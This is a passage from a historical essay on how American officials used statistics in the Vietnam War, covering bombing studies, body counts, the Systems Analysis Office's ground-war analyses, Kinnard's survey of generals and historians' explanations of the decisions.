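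Many of them took part in a second study, which JASON submitted in December 1967. *The Air War in North Vietnam*, the next volume of the secret history, calls it probably the most categorical rejection of the bombing by any official or semi-official group. The study concluded that, as of October 1967, the bombing had had "no measurable effect" on Hanoi's ability to support the war in the South. This was broader than the 1966 conclusion, which was limited to direct effects and the level of fighting at the time. The North had sent more than 86,000 men south in 1966 and equipped its forces there with modern weapons. The group examined nine other ways of using air power, including mining the ports and attacking the dikes, but could not devise a bombing campaign in the North that would reduce the flow of men.

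The bombing may have had an effect that no one could measure. The flow grew during the campaign, but no one could observe how much it would have grown without the bombing. At about the same time, the Joint Staff and the Pentagon's international security office completed a study called SEACABIN, which concluded that a halt would let the North substantially increase the flow. SEACABIN also found the intelligence too uncertain to show whether the bombing was setting an upper limit on Hanoi's support for the war. Paul Warnke, the official who sent JASON's report to McNamara, read SEACABIN selectively when he cited it as further support for the view that a pause would add little to the enemy's strength.

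### Aid and losses

JASON reported in 1967 that North Vietnam had received more than four times as much in aid as it had lost in bombing damage. Other official studies made similar comparisons but did not all count the same things.

| Study | Losses from bombing | Aid from allies | Aid per dollar lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| JASON, 1966 | $86 million by mid-July 1966 | $250–400 million in 1965 alone | $2.90–4.70 |
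| JASON, 1967 | More than $370 million | Almost $1.6 billion since the bombing began, $1 billion of it military | About $4.30 |
| Systems Analysis Office, January 1968 | $458 million, including lost production | $490 million increase in economic aid over the prewar average | $1.07 |
| Nixon administration review, 1969 | $770 million | $3 billion | $3.90 |

The Systems Analysis Office made the fairest economic comparison. It counted only the increase in aid, because some aid would have come without any bombing, and it added $294 million in lost production to the $164 million of destroyed factories, bridges and power plants. By this accounting, the North roughly broke even. JASON's ratio exaggerates how much better off the country was, because it included a billion dollars of military aid, much of it presumably weapons that the North was using up in the war. By either calculation, the bombing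 was not making Hanoi too poor to fight.

In a similar calculation for labor, the office found that the air war had created a need for about 750,000 more workers and soldiers over three years, and that population growth had supplied 720,000. Bombed factories and evacuated cities had also freed people for repair work.

These totals do not include deaths. The 1969 review estimated that American air strikes had killed about 52,000 civilians in the North. It also found that individual living standards had fallen even though the total supply of goods had risen.

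### McNamara's change of mind and the barrier

JASON's leaders presented their findings to McNamara on August 30, 1966, and a week later he flew to Massachusetts to discuss them in more detail. In October he advised Johnson not to increase the bombing, using the same flat-of-the-curve argument his office had used for nuclear weapons. Attack sorties against the North had risen from about 4,000 a month to 12,000 in less than a year. McNamara estimated that the roads would still be adequate if they lost a third of their capacity and the fighting in the South doubled. He concluded that another 1,000 or even 5,000 sorties a month would make no significant difference. By his figures, 5,000 sorties would mean the loss of about 20 aircraft and 20 men, and would cost about $100 million.

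The Pentagon's historians believe JASON had a "powerful and perhaps decisive influence" on McNamara. They infer this from the timing, his quick adoption of the group's main proposal and the similarities between its report and his memorandum. But the fuel strikes had already disappointed him, and he had asked the group to study the barrier it proposed. JASON probably strengthened a change of mind that had already begun.

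The barrier was meant to replace much of the bombing as a way of stopping infiltration. One part would run along the southern edge of the demilitarized zone between the two Vietnams and into Laos, to stop people on foot. Another would cover the truck roads in Laos. Aircraft would drop 20 million small mines a month, and possibly 25 million aspirin-sized "button bomblets" that made a noise when someone stepped on them. Acoustic sensors would pick up the explosions or trucks, and patrol planes listening around the clock would call in air strikes. The sensors' batteries would last only two weeks, so the system would need 1,600 new sensors a month. JASON put the cost at about $800 million a year.

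The group expected the North to learn to get past the first version of the barrier after a time it could not estimate "but which we fear may be short". It warned that troops could sweep the mines, fool the sensors or lure aircraft into ambushes, and that supplies could go by sea or through Cambodia. The group also thought it would be hard to tell whether the barrier was working, because the enemy had supplies stored along the way and American estimates of the traffic were unreliable.

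JASON's objection to the bombing, that the enemy needed very few supplies, also applied to the barrier. The group designed it for truck traffic carrying up to 180 tons of supplies a day. If it had stopped 90 percent of that, 18 tons would still have got through, 50 percent more than the CIA's estimate of the enemy's daily needs in the South in late 1965. The comparison is rough because those needs were growing with the fighting, but the barrier would have had to be extraordinarily effective.

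Military leaders disliked the plan. In April 1966 Admiral Sharp, who commanded American forces in the Pacific and ran the air war, had estimated that a barrier would need seven or eight divisions and up to four years. In September he called it impracticable. The Joint Chiefs worried that the services would have to pay for it out of their existing programs. McNamara went ahead anyway and put Lieutenant General Alfred Starbird in charge.

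The bombing also continued. Johnson tried to compromise between McNamara and the military, and he approved more targets in 1967. McNamara's departure was already public when JASON submitted its second study. Johnson curtailed the bombing in March 1968 and halted it throughout the North that November. The secret history credits the late studies with providing the analytical basis for the March decision, but Johnson made it after the Tet Offensive, when he had many other reasons to reconsider.

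### Whether the restrictions caused the failure

Air Force leaders and the Joint Chiefs instead thought the results were poor because the United States had bombed too little, too slowly and in the wrong places. By the end of October 1965, pilots had struck only 126 of the 240 targets on the Chiefs' list, and 75 of the rest were in areas that Washington had put off limits. Senator John Stennis held hearings on the issue in August 1967, where Sharp testified that bombing from a longer target list had begun to hurt the enemy over the previous three months. The Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee's *Air War Against North Vietnam* (1967) blamed "overly restrictive controls, limitations, and the doctrine of 'gradualism'".

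The fuel strikes partly support this argument. In November 1965 the Chiefs warned that the North was burying small fuel tanks around Hanoi and that delay would let it disperse more fuel. Washington waited seven months, during which the press speculated about the strikes. An attack that November would probably have caused the North more trouble.

It is less likely that heavier bombing would have cut off supplies to the South. In February 1966 every American intelligence service except the Air Force's endorsed an estimate of the effects of a much heavier campaign, which would destroy all known fuel depots, close the ports and attack the land routes from China. They concluded that the North could still send substantially more supplies south than it had in 1965, and that it could find new ways to import fuel, probably within a few weeks.

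By October 1967, according to JASON, bombers had struck virtually every significant target outside Hanoi and Haiphong and some inside the two cities. In his report for that year, Sharp listed 5,261 motor vehicles, 2,475 pieces of railroad rolling stock and 11,425 boats destroyed or damaged, but acknowledged that the North's transport inventories were about the same size as when the year began. His best evidence of the bombing's effect was congestion at Haiphong. An average of 4,400 short tons arrived there every day, and by October the damaged roads and railways could carry away only about 2,700. The backlog hurt the North's economy, but the forces in the South needed only a tiny fraction of the cargo.

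The United States had not yet tried closing the ports. It mined them in 1972, but a success then would not prove that the Chiefs had been right in 1965. By 1972, North Vietnam was attacking with tanks and heavy artillery, which required far more fuel and ammunition than guerrilla warfare did.

### The same truck losses, two conclusions

When Richard Nixon became president in January 1969, he sent the agencies a list of questions about the war. The White House order, *Situation in Vietnam* (1969), also known as National Security Study Memorandum 1 (NSSM 1), required each agency to answer separately. A U.S. Air Force history dates the day-and-night campaign against supply routes in Laos to April 1965. The agencies agreed about the losses there but disagreed about what they meant.

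MACV, the Joint Chiefs, the CIA and the Office of the Secretary of Defense all agreed that bombing destroyed 12 to 14 percent of the trucks observed moving through Laos and 20 to 35 percent of the supplies. MACV and the Chiefs argued that the enemy could not replace these losses, so each load destroyed meant one less for its forces in the South. The CIA and the Secretary's office argued that those forces needed only 10 to 15 truckloads a day and that the North had plenty more to send.

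Suppose the forces in the South need 15 truckloads a day and bombing destroys 35 percent of the truckloads sent. If the North can send only 15, fewer than 10 arrive and the bombing is working. If it can send 23, about 15 arrive and the forces still get what they need, though the North has to send more to supply them. The percentage destroyed is the same in both cases.

The evidence on trucks supported the CIA's view. According to *Memo 1 Jun 67* (1967), a declassified memorandum on the supply routes, the North used fewer than 400 trucks to carry supplies through Laos to the South Vietnamese border, out of an inventory of 12,000 to 13,000. Over 16 months it had lost about 3,400 trucks to air attack and imported at least 4,400. Even if losses doubled, it could replace the trucks from its inventory or by importing more.

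The agencies disagreed in much the same way about two key roads near the passes into Laos. MACV said its bombing had blocked them 80 percent of the time in late 1968. The other side answered that the enemy used less than 15 percent of the available road capacity and kept building bypasses. Even by MACV's count, the roads were open 20 percent of the time. If the 15 percent figure applied to them, that was enough to carry all the usual traffic, provided drivers waited for the roads to open.

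Because Nixon had asked for separate answers, he could see that the dispute was about whether the North could replace its losses. If he had received only the agreed figure, that bombing destroyed 20 to 35 percent of the supplies, he could easily have concluded the campaign was working.

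## The Systems Analysis Office's own studies of the ground war

On the ground, too, attrition could work only if the enemy failed to replace its losses. In 1967 Enthoven's Systems Analysis Office began using numbers to argue that this was unlikely, because the enemy largely decided how much fighting there was.

### A monthly report with rebuttals

The office circulated this work in its *Southeast Asia Analysis Report*, publishing fifty issues between January 1967 and January 1972. About 350 copies a month went to the military services, the headquarters in Hawaii and Saigon, the State Department, the CIA and the White House. Thayer, who reprinted every article in 1975, writes that the office wanted other agencies to tell it when it was wrong. The office printed rebuttals, often with a reply.

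In a November 1968 survey, 52 of 55 recipients called the report useful. One headquarters replied that the report met no essential need there, but asked to keep receiving seven copies. An official on MACV's pacification staff called it "the best analytical periodical I've seen yet on Vietnam (though there's not much competition)". Critics worried about "distorted impressions" and thought the wide circulation implied that the Secretary of Defense agreed with the articles. The first page carried a notice that the report was not an official publication.

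McNamara was partly responsible for this openness. Enthoven recalled advising him in 1961 not to demand copies of all the department's studies, because that would pressure their authors to distort them. McNamara demanded them anyway and told Enthoven that his staff's job was to keep them honest.

### Who started the fights

"The Strategy of Attrition", published in May 1967, sorted 56 firefights from 1966 by how they began. Each fight involved at least a platoon, and the analysts used detailed accounts that the military writers S.L.A. Marshall and F.J. West had compiled with the services' support. In May 1969 the office did the same with 68 fights that Army historians had described.

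| How the fight began | 1967 study | 1969 study |
|---|---|---|
| Enemy attacked a fixed American position | 17 | 22 |
| Enemy ambushed or encircled a moving American unit | 13 | 8 |
| Enemy attacked Americans as they landed by helicopter | 7 | 2 |
| Moving Americans were surprised by a dug-in enemy | 7 | 14 |
| Americans knowingly attacked a dug-in enemy | 3 | 15 |
| Americans ambushed a moving enemy unit | 5 | 5 |
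| Neither side planned the fight | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 56 | 68 |

The first study concluded that the enemy had willingly stood and fought in 47 of the 56 cases, or 84 percent. In 44 of those, or 79 percent of all cases, the American commander started at a disadvantage because the enemy's timing, position or strength surprised him. In the other three, the Americans knew what they were attacking. The 1969 study counted such fights as started by the Americans, so it found that the enemy started 68 percent. Under the first study's broader test, that figure would have been 90 percent.

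An Army study of a different set of battles, fought in late 1965 and early 1966, found that the enemy started 88 percent of them. The Army had no obvious reason to exaggerate the figure.

These percentages depend on which fights someone chose to write up, though not on body counts. American deaths averaged 7.1 per fight in the 1969 sample, compared with 2.2 across all contacts in the region around Saigon. Historians were unlikely to write about a patrol that surprised three guerrillas on a trail, so the samples probably contain too few small fights that the Americans started.

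The evidence on how the enemy's losses occurred was much thinner. The analysts read the reports commanders wrote after 77 of the 186 American operations that ended between January and October 1966. These reports claimed 9,458 enemy killed or captured, but the narratives explained only 3,600 of them, or 38 percent. The analysts set aside 385 losses to causes such as aircraft, artillery and mines. Of the remaining explained losses, 1,982, or 62 percent, came in fights the enemy had sought. These were only 21 percent of the total claimed, so the conclusion would be wrong if most of the unexplained losses came from fights the Americans had forced.

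### If the enemy sets the pace

On May 1, 1967, Enthoven used this argument in a memorandum opposing MACV's latest request for troops. MACV wanted at least 85,800 more people and preferably 200,000, which would have brought the total to about 670,000. The memorandum appears in the Pentagon Papers' *U.S. Ground Strategy and Force Deployments*. Enthoven wrote that, on the most optimistic assumptions, the larger force would raise enemy losses to 3,700 a week, about 400 more than the enemy could stand, and that "in theory, we'd then wipe them out in 10 years."

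| Assumption | Enemy losses per week | Compared with the 3,300 it could sustain |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 more Americans, with the unusually favorable kill ratio of early 1967 | 3,700 | 400 too many |
| 200,000 more Americans, with the average kill ratio of 1966 | 2,100 | 1,200 to spare |
| The enemy controls its losses, whatever the size of the American force | About 2,000 | 1,300 to spare |

A simple model shows why control of the pace matters. Suppose the enemy loses 800 people a week to American operations whatever it does, and another 50 in each attack it chooses to make. With 3,300 replacements a week, it can make 50 attacks a week without shrinking. If the Americans double the losses they can force, to 1,600, the enemy can cut its attacks to 34 and still replace everyone it loses. Its army shrinks against its will only when the forced losses alone exceed 3,300, about four times the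 original level. The figure of 800 is invented, but it is about 38 percent of a weekly total of 2,100, and 38 percent is the share of explained losses that came in fights the enemy had not sought.

Making fewer attacks would also have had drawbacks for the enemy. The 1969 study acknowledged that the enemy could not hide in Laos and Cambodia indefinitely, because it also wanted to protect its political organization in the South and keep American casualties high. An American strategy that failed to exhaust the enemy might still have given the villages some relief.

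Some of the memorandum's other numbers were weaker. Enthoven wrote that "our forces" had grown by 23 percent between the first and last quarters of 1966, but enemy losses by only 13 percent. The same percentages can be calculated from a table in the office's February 1967 report, which Thayer reprints, if "our forces" includes the South Vietnamese. In that table, the enemy lost 1.81 people a week for every thousand allied troops in early 1966 and 1.85 in early 1967. Losses had therefore kept up with the growth in forces if the comparison ends slightly later. Enthoven answered that losses had since fallen again, as one would expect if the enemy was choosing when to fight.

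An attachment calculated that the United States needed 28 fewer battalions than it had already planned to send. At the end of 1966 it and its allies, not counting South Vietnam, had 98 infantry battalions: 34 were patrolling around their bases, 46 were on operations based on good intelligence, and 18 were on operations that the analysts considered predictably unproductive. The enemy had 151 battalions and had won no battles, so the analysts decided that one mobile battalion was enough for every three of the enemy's. By this rule the forces already planned could handle 235 enemy battalions. But 1966 showed only that 46 battalions had been enough that year, not how many would be enough if the enemy changed its plans. The analysts wrote that their factors needed confirmation in practice, but they also saw no sign of enemy victories "in the foreseeable future", nine months before the Tet Offensive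 began. The calculation has the kind of false rigor that critics attribute to the office, although here the analysts were arguing for a smaller war.

Enthoven relied on more than calculations. His memorandum opened with the strength of North Vietnamese nationalism and described the war as a race between building a viable South Vietnam and losing the American public's support.

When he took it to McNamara, McNamara already agreed and had ordered a draft for the president that made the same political arguments. The Pentagon's historians write that the "hard" data was the kind of support McNamara "understood and appreciated", and that it strengthened most of what he already believed. McNamara asked for more detail on the enemy's control of engagements. According to an Air Force history, the administration settled on a ceiling of 525,000 troops, which was about 55,000 more than it had already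 planned and less than MACV's smaller request.

### Deaths and attacks, month by month

In September 1968 the office tested the idea on the whole war instead of selected fights. Deaths on both sides should rise and fall with allied operations if the Americans controlled the pace, and with enemy attacks if the enemy did. The analysts compared the monthly figures and repeated the comparison in January 1970. The percentages show how much of the monthly variation in deaths each measure statistically accounted for. "Allied operations" counts only operations by a battalion or more in which troops met the enemy.

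| Period | Enemy attacks: enemy deaths | Enemy attacks: US deaths | Allied operations: enemy deaths | Allied operations: US deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1965–December 1967 | 55% | 63% | 5% | 2% |
| January 1966–June 1968 | 84% | 87% | 7% | 10% |
| July 1968–November 1969 | 77% | 22% | 66% | 63% |

The 1968 study used the middle period and concluded that any strategy of attrition was "untenable" if the enemy kept control of its losses. It estimated that the enemy could fight for at least three more years even at the loss rates of early 1968, which included Tet.

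The relationship with enemy attacks was weaker before the 1968 offensives, so those few months account for part of this result. But the number of allied operations explained almost nothing in either of the first two periods. The 1968 study also measured the days that battalions spent on operations. This measure accounted for 39 percent of the variation in enemy deaths, less than half as much as enemy attacks did, and was moderately related to American deaths. Inflated body counts are a smaller problem than they might seem, because the strongest relationship was with American deaths, which the military counted accurately.

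The Army's staff had a better objection, which the office printed in October. The staff argued that none of the study's measures of allied activity, including battalion days, was comparable with an enemy attack. One measure was the number of operations that met the enemy. An operation with a dozen fights added no more to that count than an operation with one, so the fighting could increase twelvefold without changing the count. The count did follow deaths closely after June 1968, so it could show a relationship, but it may have failed to show one before then.

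The analysts also saw that enemy attacks could not easily explain most enemy deaths directly, because each large attack would have had to result in about 206 deaths and each small one in 30. They suggested that during the months with the most attacks, the enemy was also more willing to stand and fight when American operations found it. This is plausible, but they could not confirm it from the monthly totals.

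The two sides also disagreed about what "initiative" meant. The Army argued that a force that used its initiative mainly to avoid combat was not trying to dominate the battlefield. The office replied that this standard suited a war like the one in Korea, but that in Vietnam the enemy was trying to outlast the United States and so needed to control its own casualties.

By January 1970 the office had evidence against its earlier conclusion. Enemy attacks no longer explained much of the variation in American deaths, and the analysts thought the initiative might have shifted toward the Americans. They suggested that American tactics had improved and that five years of losses, especially in the 1968 offensives, might have weakened the communist forces. The new data covered only 17 months, but if the analysts were right, attrition had partly worked, largely because the enemy had chosen to attack.

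### Patrols and a warning before Tet

In June 1967 the office proposed replacing many of the Army's large sweeps with small, hidden patrols that would call in artillery and aircraft. Marine reconnaissance patrols, typically of 14 men, had killed or captured 36 enemy troops for every man they lost, compared with 6.7 in conventional operations. The analysts wanted to assign about half the combat battalions' strength to patrols, and estimated that this would raise enemy losses by 40 percent without increasing allied losses.

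The Marines had run only 836 such patrols in a year. The plan called for 13,000 a month, including 4,000 by the South Vietnamese, and the analysts assumed that the American and other foreign troops would do nearly as well as the Marine specialists. The Army's staff answered that a patrol often couldn't tell how many people its bombardment had killed, and that there was not enough artillery and air power to support some 3,700 patrols at once. The staff added that large operations also captured food, broke up bases and relieved pressure on the villages. It wrote that attrition was "not conclusive in determining status of progress". The officers were defending aims that were hard to count, while the civilians built their case on enemy casualty figures, though they also pointed out that the enemy could restore many of its bases within a month.

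Another of the office's articles used hardly any statistics. In December 1967 it compared the allied plan for 1968 with an article by General Vo Nguyen Giap, North Vietnam's defense minister. The analysts thought Giap meant to lure American troops to the borders so that local forces and small elite units could attack the populated areas those troops left behind. The Army's staff called Giap's article "purposely misleading" and listed the advantages of fighting near the borders. In January the office replied that the problem urgently needed closer study. The office had recognized the danger to the populated areas, but it did not predict Tet because it expected the year's biggest battles in the border provinces.

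### Enthoven and Smith's defense

Enthoven and Smith defended the office's record on Vietnam in *How Much Is Enough?* According to the review in Time's *Books* section, they argued that the office's technical role kept it out of the major decisions on the war and that the Joint Chiefs dismissed its informal studies. Enthoven had made a similar argument in his 1968 interview, blaming most of the Pentagon's unsatisfactory experiences on "not enough analysis rather than too much".

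They were right that the office had little say in how the Army fought. In the argument over patrols, the Army's staff insisted that only the commander on the ground could decide, and the office later wrote nearly the same about fighting on the borders. They were also right that the analysis came late. By the end of 1966, large American ground forces had been in combat for more than a year, but according to the Pentagon's historians, nobody had yet questioned the attrition strategy by asking "Who initiates the battles when they do occur?"

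The defense is less convincing on troop numbers. An earlier volume of the Pentagon Papers records that Enthoven reported on the Army's changes to the deployment plan in 1966, and the historians call his office the "vanguard of the reaction" against the 1967 troop request. McNamara already had doubts, so it is hard to say how much the office changed the outcome, but it clearly took part in the decision.

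More analysis of the same records might not have helped either, because more than 60 percent of the enemy losses in the reports for 1966 had no usable explanation. MACV would first have had to make its commanders write better reports.

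## Surveys, memoirs and histories: did the numbers drive the decisions?

After the war, Douglas Kinnard surveyed Army generals about it, and most of those who responded said that commanders had often inflated their body counts. Kinnard, a retired brigadier general and political scientist, had worked with these figures himself as MACV's chief of operations analysis in 1966 and 1967.

### Kinnard's survey

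In September 1974, when South Vietnam still existed, Kinnard mailed 60 questions to 173 generals who had held commands in Vietnam between 1965 and 1972, according to Jones's Army War College article *Post-War Truth Telling*. They ranged from brigadier generals commanding separate brigades to the four-star heads of MACV. Kinnard promised them anonymity, and 64 percent (about 111) replied. He published the results in 1977 as *The War Managers*.

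| Answer | Share of those who replied | Possible share of all 173 |
|---|---|---|
| Body counts were "often inflated" | 61% | 39–75% |
| The kill ratio was a misleading way to estimate progress | 55% | 35–71% |
| American objectives were unclear or needed rethinking | 68% | 44–80% |
| Search and destroy was unsound, or became so | 58% | 37–73% |
| The US should have stopped at advisers, or the war was not worth it | 53% | 34–70% |

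The last column shows the lowest and highest each result could be, if none or all of the generals who did not reply agreed. Kinnard approached the whole group instead of a random sample, so the main uncertainty is what the third who did not reply thought. At least 39 percent of the generals considered the body count unreliable, but the survey cannot show that most did.

Many respondents added comments, and History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard* quotes one who wrote that "many commanders resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their removal from command. *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013) recounts how a colonel explained a low body count by saying that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. The general answered, "Well, brigade commanders aren't." But the pressure did not sway every commander. General Frederick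 Weyand, who led the 25th Infantry Division, told HistoryNet that he didn't know his division's body count and didn't much care.

The obituary also shows how a survey result can become overstated when repeated. Kinnard told The Washington Post that 61 percent had called the body count "grossly exaggerated", but the answer they had chosen was "often inflated", which could describe frequent small exaggerations.

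The generals had held senior posts in the failed war they were judging, so they had reasons to blame others. *Review of The War Managers (1977) by Douglas Kinnard* (2007) reports that about nine in ten were critical of the newspapers. The Wilson Quarterly's *Lessons Soldiers View* (1983) observes that among Army veterans of Vietnam more generally, older officers tended to blame McNamara and other civilians, while younger ones tended to blame the senior generals. A survey in 1974 cannot show when a general stopped believing the figures. A general who already distrusted them in 1967 but still passed them on was not misled himself and may have helped to mislead others.

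The promise of anonymity probably made the answers more honest. After the book came out, Westmoreland called Kinnard several times to ask who had made a particular comment, and Kinnard refused to tell him.

Experience in the field did not make the generals good forecasters. In the same survey, 57 percent called the South Vietnamese army adequate and gave it a better than even chance of holding out, and another 8 percent rated it higher. The army collapsed the following April. One collapse cannot prove that odds slightly above even were wrong. But these generals were among the most experienced judges available, they were giving their own opinions instead of reading from a table, and only a quarter of them doubted that the army could withstand a firm push.

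### Did the figures deceive McNamara and Johnson?

Kinnard's results show what generals thought of the figures, but not whether the figures changed decisions in Washington. Historians disagree about that, and what better data would have done depends on which explanation is right. If bad metrics misled the leaders, accurate ones might have led them to change course. If the leaders already doubted they would win, accurate figures would mainly have made the war harder to defend in public. If the Army and the other agencies were just doing what they knew how to do, accurate figures would have gone to people with little reason or ability to act on them.

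A well-known but apocryphal story illustrates the first explanation in its purest form. In 1969, officials feed a Pentagon computer everything they know about the two sides, including population, industrial output and numbers of tanks and aircraft, and ask when the United States will win. The answer is "You won in 1964." Harry Summers, an Army colonel, retold it in his 1982 book *On Strategy* as a bitter story that people passed around near the end of the war. The joke is a fair criticism of leaving the enemy's will out of a calculation, but it is not evidence that anyone in the Pentagon ran this calculation.

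The better evidence for deception comes from 1962 and 1963. According to Moïse, McNamara and General Harkins were then the two officials who most conspicuously pressed for statistics that showed progress. Moïse thinks McNamara could not have kept believing in progress for much longer when he objected to Sarris's memorandum in October 1963. Within two months he conceded that the war was in trouble and stopped pushing for favorable figures. On this account, McNamara had helped to produce the numbers that misled him.

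That was more than a year before Johnson sent large ground forces into combat, so McNamara's early faith in the figures is a poor explanation for that decision. It may have delayed a reassessment of the war at a time when leaving would have been easier.

### Private doubts

In July 1965, as Johnson was deciding on the ground war, his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, wrote to him that the advisers "all had grave objections to major U.S. ground force deployments", according to the Wilson Quarterly's *Misadventure Revisited* (1983). They had nevertheless moved from using troops to guard bases to using them in active combat as a communist victory came closer. That December, McNamara agreed with Johnson that no military action they took would guarantee victory. By the end of the year there were more than 184,000 American troops in Vietnam, and the plans for 1966 called for 400,000.

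Leslie Gelb, who had directed the Pentagon's secret history of the war, and the political scientist Richard Betts built their explanation on this kind of record in *The Irony of Vietnam* (1979). They argued that presidents generally knew their chances were poor and did what they thought was needed to avoid losing. They rejected the common view that the United States had stumbled into a quagmire through hubris and miscalculation. The book's subtitle, *The System Worked*, refers to their claim that officials had supplied the pessimistic estimates and carried out the policy, but the policy was wrong.

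*Dereliction of Duty* (McMaster, 1997) is harsher. McMaster, an Army officer who later became President Trump's national security adviser, blames Johnson, McNamara and the Joint Chiefs together, and the book's subtitle refers to "the Lies That Led to Vietnam". McMaster argues that the war "was lost in Washington, D.C." before the first American units arrived.

One political motive was to protect the Great Society, Johnson's program of social legislation. According to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *No Good Choices*, Johnson believed that Congress would have killed the program if he had backed away from Vietnam in 1965. A president who reasons like this needs Congress and the public to think the war is going well, even if he doesn't think so himself, and figures can help persuade them whether or not he believes them. MACV's ceiling on enemy strength and the booklet of charts Johnson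 sent around Washington both fit this explanation.

The historian Aurélie Basha i Novosejt draws on McNamara's personal papers, White House recordings and the private diary of his close aide John McNaughton. In the *Introduction* to *"I Made Mistakes"*, she argues that McNamara was pessimistic from 1962 onward but kept his doubts to himself, at first to protect his plans for withdrawal and later out of loyalty to Johnson. He publicly recommended bombing and ground troops while privately questioning their military value. In the early years, the numbers he cared most about were financial, especially the flow of dollars out of the United States because of overseas bases.

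Those numbers supported the case for a smaller war. Basha i Novosejt recounts in *Decisions, Indecisions, Visions and Revisions* that by July 1965 McNamara wanted Johnson to call up the reserves and adjust the budget to the cost of the fighting, and that Johnson did neither. McNamara's forecasts of the cost were fairly accurate, so in this case Johnson went wrong by disregarding them.

In October 1963 the White House announced that the main American military task could be finished by the end of 1965. That date is her best example of a number that leaders used without much believing it. In the recorded discussion, which *The Fall of 1963* quotes, Kennedy worried that the date might make the administration look foolish. McNamara answered that even if the fighting went on, the South Vietnamese would by then have the training to take over. "We need a way to get out of Vietnam," he told Bundy.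 Kennedy decided to announce the date and said that "if it doesn't work out we get a new date." McNamara did not entirely doubt it, though, and also said he believed the military campaign would be over by the end of 1965.

Basha i Novosejt partly acknowledges a weakness in her sources. She writes that from the fall of 1965 McNamara was trying to repair his reputation, and some of her evidence comes from interviews he gave in 1986. He was unusually candid in them and twice asked for assurances that they would stay classified, but he had also had two decades to decide how to explain himself, and loyalty is a more flattering reason for staying silent than ambition or confusion. The diary and the recordings are better evidence because they date from the time. Philip and William Taubman's biography *McNamara at War* (2025) also portrays him as continuing to run a war he had come to doubt.

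Official memoranda may be an unreliable guide to why officials made their decisions. Adam Yarmolinsky, who worked closely with McNamara, told an interviewer that the written record gives "rationalizations rather than reasons". McNamara kept his memoranda to the president as drafts until the two had settled on a position, so that nobody could say they disagreed. When asked what was missing from the record, Yarmolinsky replied, "Probably everything. Almost everything." A memorandum full of statistics therefore does not show that the statistics persuaded its author. Similarly, the CIA's and JASON's studies of the bombing may have given McNamara arguments for something he already thought.

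There is stronger evidence of private doubt than of deception in the 1965 decision to fight. But private doubt is a weaker explanation of the war as a whole, because officials who doubted they would win still had to choose which villages to bomb and which officers to promote, and hamlet grades and body counts influenced those choices.

### Institutional habit

In his RAND study *Bureaucracy Does Its Thing*, Robert Komer (1972) thought the problem was less what leaders believed than what their organizations could do. He wrote that American policy had called for a mix of military and political measures from the start, and that officials understood the difficulties better than critics assumed. But the fighting in the field was overwhelmingly conventional. The Army had trained and equipped itself to fight the Soviet Union in Central Europe, and in Vietnam it fought the way it had prepared to.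 Airmen were similarly eager to show that strategic bombing would work.

Komer's account explains the choice of metrics as well as tactics. Military intelligence concentrated on the size and location of the enemy's large units, which it knew how to study, and neglected the political organization that controlled the villages. Because tours were short, people left soon after they had learned the job. Agencies rewarded conformity and were reluctant to examine their own performance. Replacing the body count with a better measure would have changed little if the same organizations had gone on fighting in the same way.

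Komer admitted that he could hardly be objective about events he had taken part in. He argued that pacification could not be said to have failed, because nobody had tried it on a large scale until 1967, the year he took charge of it in Saigon. He had also told Carver during the order-of-battle dispute that the true figure was beside the point, so he knew from experience how an agency could avoid examining itself. Still, like Enthoven, he thought the war had suffered from too little analysis, and his remedy included giving managers the staff for "thorough evaluation and analysis".

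In *On Vietnam and Bureaucracy* (1968), Albert Wohlstetter, a leading RAND strategist, objected that habit can explain too much. He was responding to Richard Barnet's theory, earlier and broader than Komer's, that the national security bureaucracy led the United States into wars like Vietnam almost inevitably. Wohlstetter pointed out that the same bureaucracy had canceled many weapons it could have built, including the B-70 bomber. It had also stayed out of the Chinese civil war in the late 1940s, when General George Marshall was overestimating the Soviet army at 260 divisions. Komer's claim mostly withstands this objection because he was explaining how the United States fought, not why it went to war.

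Wohlstetter argued that officials debated how many troops to send and how many targets to release, as if every choice lay on a single scale from less war to more, when they should have asked what the force was for. The basic choice was between hunting enemy units and slowly helping to build a government that could protect its people. When the military asked for more, Washington usually granted part of the request without changing the objective. Even the refusal of 206,000 more troops in 1968, which Wohlstetter admired, did not change what the troops already there were doing. This danger is harder to notice than a false figure, because every number in a debate about troop levels can be correct even if the debate is about the wrong question.

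### The odds of success

Friedman (2019) argues in *War and Chance* that officials also left out a number they needed, the chance that a policy would work. Foreign policy debates, including those over Vietnam at the highest level, often focus on which option offers the best prospects, or on whether an action is necessary, without anyone carefully assessing that chance. Suppose that sending more troops is the best option available and raises the chance of success from 10 percent to 20. It will still probably fail. A president who hears only that it doubles his chances might approve it, but if he also hears the 20 percent figure, he might ask whether the goal is worth the lives.

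Verbal estimates can hide poor odds. Before the failed invasion of Cuba at the Bay of Pigs in 1961, the Joint Chiefs told Kennedy the plan had "a fair chance of ultimate success". The officer who wrote that phrase later said they had meant odds of about three in ten. McNamara recalled taking it as a warning, but the head of the Marine Corps thought it meant the plan should work, and Kennedy came to believe the Chiefs had endorsed the plan.

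McNamara's memoir supports Friedman on Vietnam. A CIA review of it, *Thoughts Engendered by Robert McNamara's "In Retrospect"*, repeats his list of questions that went unanswered throughout Johnson's presidency, including "Could it succeed?" But officials did sometimes answer that question. According to the State Department's published notes of the December 1965 meeting, McNamara put the chance of a military solution at between one in three and one in two. He gave these rough odds once, without a clear definition of success, and Johnson kept escalating, as one would expect if his main reasons were political.

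In a review of *War and Chance*, Heard (2019), a CIA officer writing under a pen name, similarly argues that Friedman plays down the competition and politics in policymaking, where officials rarely get to reopen a whole policy and ask whether it will succeed. Reed, in another review of the book, objects that Friedman relies on vague public statements by Kennedy's officials about Vietnam and pays little attention to the State Department. Friedman accepts that some leaders, mostly at the top of government, hide their doubts on purpose, but believes that a firm custom of stating the odds would make this harder. Friedman also ran experiments to test whether numerical odds would instead create an illusion of rigor.

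Friedman (2013), in *Cumulative Dynamics and Strategic Assessment*, explains that the odds are also harder to estimate in a war of attrition than in a game of chance. Someone who keeps losing at a slot machine should become more pessimistic about winning. A war can be more like chopping down a tree, where the blows add up while the tree still stands. Leaders who persist without visible success may therefore be acting rationally.

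Suppose an enemy is certain to give up within the next ten years, and each year is equally likely. At the start, the chance of victory in the coming year is 10 percent. After five years without success, it is 20 percent, and the expected wait has fallen from five and a half years to three. Now suppose there is an even chance that the enemy will never give up.

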